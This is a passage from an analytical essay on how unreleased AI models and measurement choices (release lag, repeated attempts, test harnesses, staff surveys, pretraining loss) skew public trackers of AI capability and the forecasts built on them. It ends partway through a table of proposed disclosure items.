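The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves every model by the same proportion. An error that affects only the longest tasks would still distort the trend. If horizons actually double every four months, but METR's estimated times for its longest tasks are twice as long as they should be, analysts would count seven doublings over two years instead of six, and calculate a doubling time of 3.4 months. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could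 not test.

Multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but increased almost steadily outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

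In Lee's figures, the leading horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, mostly within the range where longer tasks were barely harder. If the doubling time has stayed the same since then, AI capability has grown faster than it did in that period.

The next table gives the state of METR's measurements for the main models discussed here.

| Model | 50% horizon | Reliability or status |
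|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | METR considers none of them robust |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Human times mostly estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 | None by mid-August 2026 | METR listed them as missing |

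The November update dealt with the shortage of long tasks, but not with missing models or slow publication. It appeared 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. By 27 November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Tests with small budgets and single attempts

Even with long enough tasks, an evaluator may get less out of a model than its developer's staff do. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The 90th percentile was $23,000, more than twice as much as in September. Researchers can spread that usage over many agents and tasks, but it still allows far more repeated attempts than a standard test does.

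METR's six attempts per task make its estimate of the average more precise. They don't show what a user could achieve by keeping the best of the six. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, four attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time:

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94

Real gains are smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks were close to its 50% horizon at the time. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed third. If the model solves those half the time, its average success rate is 50%. Four attempts with perfect selection raise this to 65%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

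With β = 1, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 67% doubles the estimated horizon if tasks of other lengths benefit in the same way. Repeated attempts could then add as much to the measured horizon as four months of progress, without any change to the model.

Combining different models can help too, since they fail on different questions. In 2026, researchers examined 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and calculated a "Capability Frontier", the best result achievable at each cost by choosing among models and repeated answers. Choosing the right model for each question cut the error rate by 54% compared with the best single model at the same cost. Choosing among repeated answers as well brought the reduction to 82%.

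Those figures are only achievable with a selector that always recognises a correct answer when there is one. Programmers can come close when a set of tests reliably identifies working code. Choosing between research proposals is much harder, because a bad choice may take months to discover. Picking at random among a model's answers gives the same average success rate as a single attempt.

More spending also stops helping once a model stops producing useful ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. GPT-5.5 cut it by about another 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or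 $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The best model was cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300.

Test settings can also determine which model appears to lead. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at its highest effort setting, which allows the most computing power. At the next setting down, it tied with its rivals at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In OpenAI's own charts, its new models reached most scores at a much lower price than Anthropic's did, so a test with a fixed budget could rank them differently from a test at maximum effort.

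Ordinary work can be harder for AI than the tests, whatever the budget. Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He got nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the ECI were 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. A tracker can therefore underestimate the best model's performance on well-defined tasks while readers of its charts overestimate how much of a researcher's work that model can do.

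## How forecasts inherit the missing models

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a tracker's best current result, assume a rate of growth and work out when results will reach a chosen threshold. If the tracker hasn't scored the best model, the starting value is too low. The growth rate may be wrong too, because forecasters usually fit it to the same data. The forecast date also depends on whether a model only its developer can use counts as reaching the threshold.

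### A forecast that had almost come true

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and 3 hours among members of the public.

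METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, and on 8 May it published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. Most of the growth that experts expected by December had therefore already happened when the survey opened:

(3.1 − 1.5) / (3.4 − 1.5) = 84%

Counting doublings is fairer than counting hours. The median expert expected 1.18 doublings from 1.5 hours. Mythos Preview was already 1.05 doublings above 1.5 hours, which is 89% of the increase the median expert expected and 86% of what superforecasters expected. It had also passed the public's forecast, and Naam's figure of four hours for the model would put it above all three forecasts.

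The starting value was only part of the problem. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the long-run rate of about 6.5 months in *Over eight months of progress in two*, whose author estimated it by eye and put the rate since 2024 at three to four months. Combining the two starting values with a slow and a fast growth rate gives very different forecasts for the end of 2026:

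| Starting value on 20 April | Doubling about every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, METR's published record | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours, Mythos Preview | 7.0 hours | 13 hours |

Correcting the starting value roughly doubles the forecast, and so does switching to the faster growth rate. If the faster rate held for the rest of the year, the experts' median was too low by a factor of almost four. The missing model accounts for about half of that error on a logarithmic scale.

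### What the respondents could have known

Every respondent could have known that Mythos Preview existed, because Anthropic announced it 13 days before the survey opened. They could also have roughly estimated its time horizon. Before METR published its result, Todd used the correlation between METR's horizons and Anthropic's index to estimate an 80% horizon of about six hours. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would have thought the model had already far exceeded the year-end medians. The estimate was almost twice the figure METR later published.

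METR's own number was public for only the last four days of the 22-day survey. A few respondents may have had private information earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the panel behind the survey, lists "key technical staff at frontier AI companies" among the panel's experts. Anthropic's employees had been able to use an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so any of them on the panel could have judged its strength without seeing METR's result.

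The published medians combine early answers with late ones, and insiders' answers with everyone else's. Some respondents may already have raised their forecasts because of the Mythos Preview announcement, in which case the forecasts would otherwise have been even lower. The 89% therefore measures how much of the expected growth already existed, but not how many respondents overlooked it.

### Growth rates fitted to released models

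An error in the growth rate causes a larger forecast error the further away the threshold is, because the waiting time is the distance to the threshold divided by the growth rate. If the true rate is 14 ECI points a year, a starting value that is 4.7 points too low makes the forecast date four months too late, however distant the threshold. If the starting value is right but a lengthening release lag makes the rate look like 9.3 points a year, the forecast wait is 18 months instead of 12 for a threshold 14 points away, and four and a half years instead of three for one 42 points away.

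In April 2026, the choice of growth rate depended heavily on one model that was not generally available, Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* assumed a threefold acceleration, near the midpoint of Anthropic's two estimates. This acceleration would shorten the doubling time of the 50% horizon from three months to one.

The essay put this rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. This gave a forecast of about February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can automate all AI research. A two-month doubling time moved the date to about August 2027. The essay says Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, so neither date was a firm prediction, but the forecast could move by six months depending on how much weight Mythos Preview was given.

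By November, leaving out the newest internal models mattered less. Anthropic's own index was rising about 26 points a year without them and 29 with them, so a threshold 30 points away was 14 or 12.5 months off, a difference of about six weeks. A forecaster still using the old rate of 15 points a year would expect to wait two years.

### When a hidden model counts

Forecasts of "general AI" or "automated research" can refer to different events even when their technical standards are similar. The rules below treat unreleased models in four ways.

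| Forecast | What has to happen | Can an unreleased model count? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 80% time horizon | A model reaches the horizon on METR's benchmark | Yes, if METR publishes the result |
| Forecasting Research Institute, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | A system that meets the definition is commercially available, and most panellists agree that AGI exists | No |
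| Metaculus, "weakly general" and "general" AI | Someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system | Yes, once its developer announces it |
| AI Futures Project, automated coding and research | A company would rather do without its human staff than without AI | Yes, even if it is secret |

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also be a commercial product, so a system that did all this inside a laboratory would not qualify until its developer sold it. Sales to a small group of approved customers might be enough, since the definition sets no minimum number of eligible buyers.

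The titles of two long-running questions about general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, require a system to be announced but not released. A qualifying system could therefore settle a question if its developer announced and demonstrated it but kept it internal, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model, but not if nobody outside the developer had heard of it, even if it had existed for a year.

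### How a lag moves the date

Suppose the visible frontier is 28 ECI points below some threshold on 1 December 2026, progress is a steady 14 points a year, and developers release models four months after finishing them. Extending the visible line gives a date of 1 December 2028. The true frontier is already 4.7 points higher, so a developer will have a qualifying system by 1 August 2028. If the milestone means "exists", the forecast is four months late:

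date the system exists = date from the visible line − current lag

If the milestone means "is publicly available", the developer's delay at that point also matters:

date of release = date from the visible line − current lag + lag when the system is finished

With a constant lag, the last two terms cancel and the visible line gives the right date. A forecaster who subtracted four months to allow for hidden models would then predict the release too early. The cancellation fails if developers change how long they wait:

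| Release lag when the system is finished | Date the system exists | Date of public release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 August 2028 | 1 October 2028 |
| 4 months, as now | 1 August 2028 | 1 December 2028 |
| 12 months | 1 August 2028 | 1 August 2029 |
| Developer never releases it | 1 August 2028 | Never |

A forecast of public availability can therefore be exactly right even if the forecaster is wrong about the true frontier. Someone who believes that developers release every model on the day they finish it would predict 1 December 2028. If the lag stays at four months, the product arrives that day and the forecast is correct. The forecaster would still be wrong by four months about when the developer's own staff could first use the system, and safeguards planned for December would come too late to cover that early use.

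Faster growth doesn't shift the forecast date any further, as long as the growth is steady. A four-month lag hides twice as many points at 28 points a year as at 14, but developers also gain those points twice as fast, so the date still moves by four months. If growth speeds up only after the forecast, the date moves less, because developers would gain the 4.7 points hidden today in two months at 28 points a year.

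### How the AI Futures Project treats internal models

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The SAR milestone applies a similar test to research, comparing automated researchers alone with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both milestones describe a company's internal use, so its release policy doesn't affect when it reaches them. Outsiders may have trouble telling whether a company has reached either one, because they would need to know what it would choose.

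The August version of the project's model only partly accounted for unreleased systems. It set the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Because 161 was close to the best public score, this starting value seems not to have accounted for a stronger internal model, although Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July. At that growth rate, each point missing from the starting value would make a forecast based on the index about three and a half weeks late.

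The authors gave more weight to a method that avoids this problem. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes in its simplest form that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for an Automated Coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = about 21 months

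An uplift of 2 gives a forecast date of May 2028. Engineers at AI companies can use internal models, so their uplift includes the effect of models that no tracker has scored. But outsiders have to estimate that uplift from surveys and guesswork. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, a figure Kokotajlo discounted after weighing it against lower estimates. Using 4 instead of 2 would bring the date forward by eight months, to September 2027.

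*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also adjusts the date of Mythos Preview, but it makes the date later, whereas a correction for release lag would move it earlier, to when Anthropic finished the model. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The update lengthens this doubling time to about 3.5 months by giving Mythos Preview the date on which Anthropic's old trend would have reached its score. This stops one unusually strong model from making the growth look too fast. The update also estimates uplift from public and internal AI separately, replacing the single number previously used for both.

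### After METR's November report

Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It changed little in August. METR's study of Anthropic had a larger effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical level. The calculation roughly applies METR's 80% share for AI to the extra 0.9 in its 1.9-fold acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7), so the result is unrelated to the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

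Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, all the authors forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their methods still produced different dates. Keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating employees' own estimates of their uplift gave mid-2028.

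The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models can't explain most of this change. Including them moves a forecast by weeks or a few months, but Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of the group, moved his by about a year. The larger surprise was how much AI was speeding up research, which outsiders couldn't have measured by testing the models.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that researchers' labour must speed up tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra's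 estimate is higher because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff gave METR a similar figure. The Indian Express reports that those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and they cover research work more broadly than Kokotajlo's August estimate of a factor of 2 for coding, but the difference suggests he may have discounted the earlier survey too heavily.

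Some of the evidence was public before METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters can underestimate progress inside a company even when the company publishes a relevant figure, if they don't believe the figure or don't work out what it implies.

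### Most disagreement is about what happens next

Release lag explains very little of the uncertainty in long-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens by then, experts put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The middle half of that distribution spans 26 years, and a four-month lag is just over 1% of that span. Superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', a gap nine times the lag.

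The institute also asked when a model would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours. If time horizons double every seven months, a trend starting from METR's old record of 1.5 hours reaches eight hours in September 2027, and one starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours reaches it in February 2027. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Correcting the starting value moves the trend by only seven months, while the experts' answer was more than two years later than the uncorrected trend. The experts must have expected growth to slow, or doubted the trend for some other reason.

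Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project adjusted their model's results in their August forecasts because of similar doubts. Lifland chose later dates than the model's because it might contain mistakes and might underestimate the difficulty of obtaining training data. He had done the same with an earlier model, choosing a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for obstacles nobody had thought of.

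METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within a year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. OpenAI's data show why bottlenecks are hard to judge. Its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. A forecaster who expects the weakest skills to hold back the rest will predict a much later date than one who expects them to catch up, even if both know which models exist.

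Naam thinks influential forecasts are too aggressive for a related reason. He argues that the length of real research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would imply. His objection is about how well benchmark results carry over to ordinary work, so revealing a stronger internal model would answer it only if that model also did better on real tasks.

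A lag of a few months matters much more for short forecasts. The AI Futures Model's median of February 2027 was only three months away when it was published. If a company finished a SAR that month and released it four months later, its customers couldn't use it until June.

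## Correcting the picture with developers' own results

Developers know how well their unreleased models perform, so the most direct way to correct a public trend is to add the results they publish. A benchmark score for an unreleased model can raise the visible frontier at once. Figures on spending, staff opinion or the share of work AI does may show that research is changing, but outsiders can't use them to place a model on the ECI or METR's chart. Some internal data suggest that public charts make AI look more useful than it is.

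### Scores and dates for hidden models

System cards come closest to what trackers need. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos Preview without releasing the model, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a sign that reporting on internal models need not be burdensome.

Risk reports mostly argue about how dangerous models are, and they can miss a company's best model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic's February 2026 report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR finished reviewing the report in May, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover.

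Developers' release dates can correct a trend as much as their scores can. The March leak showed outsiders only that the public had waited at least two and a half months for a Mythos-class model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His dates make the wait about four months. At 14 ECI points a year, that raises the estimate of hidden progress from at least 2.9 points to about 4.7.

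Outsiders cannot verify such dates. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The commentator Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, but still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

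In the November statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic promised an analysis of how fast it is progressing. It does not seem to have published the analysis by early December. Securities rules may be part of the reason, since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and its post-listing quiet period lasts until 14 December.

Anthropic published a conclusion without the analysis behind it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns where the company's research is heading and the second concerns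 a single model. Neither statement includes a number that people tracking AI progress could plot.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

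Steady progress can produce a rise from 1% to 26% in six months, even though it looks like a sharp acceleration. Suppose research tasks vary in difficulty along a bell curve and Claude improves by the same amount every six months. If it could lead 1% of tasks in February and 26% in August, it could have led about 0.003% the previous August and would lead about 85% the following February. The share climbs steeply as Claude reaches the middle of the curve, where most of the tasks are. The index is therefore informative about how Anthropic works, but it can't show whether the company's models are improving faster than before.

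### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI has published more detailed data than Anthropic about AI use among its researchers. OpenAI says that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. These figures measure effort, so an agent that fails and retries all night adds to the total.

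Success rates are more informative about capability. In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. The lower half of the table shows METR's curve fitted to the two success rates in each month, using task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

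| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than recent estimates of METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed, because October's success rate declined more gradually with task length. The 80% figures are rough, since they lie well outside the range of task lengths used in the fit.

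Part of the improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to run models (25%). Raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 60% would then raise overall success from 36% to 57%, even if the model stayed the same. Changes in tasks can also hide improvement. In September, OpenAI described researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, and an agent's success rate can stay flat if its tasks get harder as it improves.

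OpenAI's own version of the ECI rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the industry since late 2024. Taken at face value, the difference amounts to two extra months of progress over a year, much less than the near-doubling METR found at Anthropic. But OpenAI's version includes tests it developed itself, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models score higher on this version than on Epoch's. That gap would inflate the measured rate of progress only if it widened over time.

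Internal data can also show whether a safety pause slowed progress at the frontier. OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop and implies that total computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. An outsider who treated the restriction as a halt in OpenAI's progress would have adjusted their estimate of the frontier too far down.

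### Pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published a more basic measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text before any further training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

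GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A newer model scored 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, and was the first to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

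*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The paper also plots a value OpenAI disclosed for an internal model but leaves it out of the fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on that model.

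A sevenfold acceleration in this measure does not mean capability accelerated sevenfold. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. In the meantime, reasoning models had appeared and the ECI had risen quickly. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself says the measure is limited because step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In early 2026, by contrast, loss began falling much faster while the best ECI score kept rising at about 15 points a year.

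The numbers also depend on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer's tokens are 10% longer than another's, a model using it can have a 10% higher loss per token and still predict the text equally well, because each token covers more text. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that its chart may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

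Microsoft soon showed that models from different companies can be compared. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other developers have neither OpenAI's test data nor its tokenizer, so they would need a shared test set and a measure such as loss per byte of text.

The cause of the acceleration may also differ between companies. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes most of its faster progress to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part to automation. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Adding both companies' results to one trend would show how fast the frontier moved, but not how much of the speed came from AI.

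### Real work and benchmark tasks

Data from inside the companies can also show that public estimates of AI capabilities are too high. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the length of tasks that AI models can complete with an 80% success rate. For real research tasks, the figures are nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while benchmark-based estimates are roughly six and nine hours.

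The 33-fold gap at OpenAI is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, that equals 20 months of progress, which is five times the effect of a four-month release lag and in the opposite direction. Unreleased models probably can't close the gap, because OpenAI's researchers already use them. Infobae reports that in one poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

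The usual reply is that success on well-specified tests and success at messy work are different things. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a reliable way to mark the answer, while a researcher's request may be vague, rely on unfamiliar internal code or change halfway through. METR attached the same caveat to its Anthropic study, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

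Naam anticipates some of this, since he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and blames benchmarks for favouring tidy tasks. His argument is a good answer to anyone who reads a nine-hour horizon as nine hours of a researcher's work. It is weaker as evidence about the frontier, because nobody has run older public models on the same internal tasks. Measuring the level bias this way would require giving a released model and an unreleased one the same sample of real work.

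An agent that can't finish a task alone may still be useful. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. A measure of unaided success leaves out any time the agent saved on tasks where a person intervened.

Naam's claim that real task lengths at OpenAI are growing far more slowly than METR's trend depends on the chosen success rate. The rough fit above also shows almost no growth in the 80% horizon since March, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but their reliability on short tasks improved much less. Google published data for only one period, so outsiders can't check whether its models followed the same pattern.

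### Picking the best of several scores

Developers often test several versions of a model before choosing one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous chatbots. The paper found that a few companies could test many private versions there and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

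Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky results. Suppose all the versions are equally good and each measured ECI score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is about what Epoch's interval of three points either way implies. The best score will then be too high on average:

| Versions tested | Average error in the best score | Equivalent progress at 14 points a year |
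|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 1.3 months |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 2.4 months |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 3.1 months |

With 27 versions, the inflation would offset about three quarters of the 4.7 points that a four-month lag hides. A tracker could then come close to the true frontier by luck, because two large errors offset each other. The real inflation would probably be smaller, because versions scored on the same tests share some of their error.

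If the versions truly differ, some of the winner's lead is real. When real differences are as large as the measurement error, the best of ten versions scores about 3.9 points above the average version, and half of that lead is luck. Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes, on average, the half due to luck.

Selection can distort the measured rate of progress as well as the scores themselves. A developer that tested one version last year and ten this year would add 2.8 points to its apparent progress. If its models really improved by 14 points, its published scores would rise by 16.8.

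### One model, two scores

The choice of test software can affect a model's score far more than chance does. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for Astra on the foundation's test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

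Both scores are real. The higher one is relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's features, but a tracker comparing Astra with other companies' models needs the lower one, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI described the test as saturated.

Epoch counts a score towards a model's entry only if it is between 10% and 90%, so only the lower score would count. The two scores also imply very different capabilities. On a benchmark as steep as the one in Epoch's ARC-AGI example, a score of 62.7% puts a model 2.5 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 33 points above. The gap is equivalent to more than two years of progress, even though both scores are for the same model. Epoch would combine either score with many others, but the example shows why a developer's result is hard to use without knowing the test conditions.

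### What staff surveys measure

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. In its May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because few people had taken part, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

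A single answer matters in a small survey. If 20 people take part and none thinks a model can replace a junior researcher, up to 14% of all staff could still think it can, at the usual 95% confidence level. That assumes the company chose the 20 at random. If it picked the model's heaviest users, or people whose work the model handles poorly, the margin of error is of little use.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

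The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If a team would just accept this trade, 60% of its people with agents get about as much done as the whole team without them, which implies that the agents raise output per person by a factor of about 1.7 (1 / 0.6). Anthropic's staff reported a much larger factor, about 12, when asked directly about their productivity.

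Anthropic's staff may have had a better model, and people who use the newest model most are more likely to be enthusiasts, but it's hard to believe that these differences explain a sevenfold gap. Part of the gap probably comes from asking people to give something up instead of asking how productive they feel. A forecast that uses such an answer therefore depends on which question was asked.

### Reports that understate progress

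Companies can also make their progress look slower than it is. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe its models were yet doubling the pace of progress.

A company's incentives depend on the type of document. In a product announcement, it benefits from appearing far ahead. In a risk report, a weaker model is easier to defend as safe, and slower progress delays the stricter measures the company has promised to take at a threshold. The error could also be innocent, since a report written in July can't include an acceleration that became clear in September. But METR's criticism was about the level of acceleration at the time, so later events don't fully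 explain the error.

So no single discount works for all of a developer's figures. Cutting every company claim by a fifth to allow for hype, for example, would have made the error in Anthropic's August report worse.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

A tracker could correct for hidden models with four pieces of information about each one.

| Item | What the developer would publish | Error it would help prevent |
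|---|---|---|
| Score | Results on several public benchmarks that the model has not maxed out, and the number of versions tested | Choosing the luckiest score |
| Test conditions | Harness, effort setting, number of attempts and active safeguards | Comparing a favourable set-up with a standard one |
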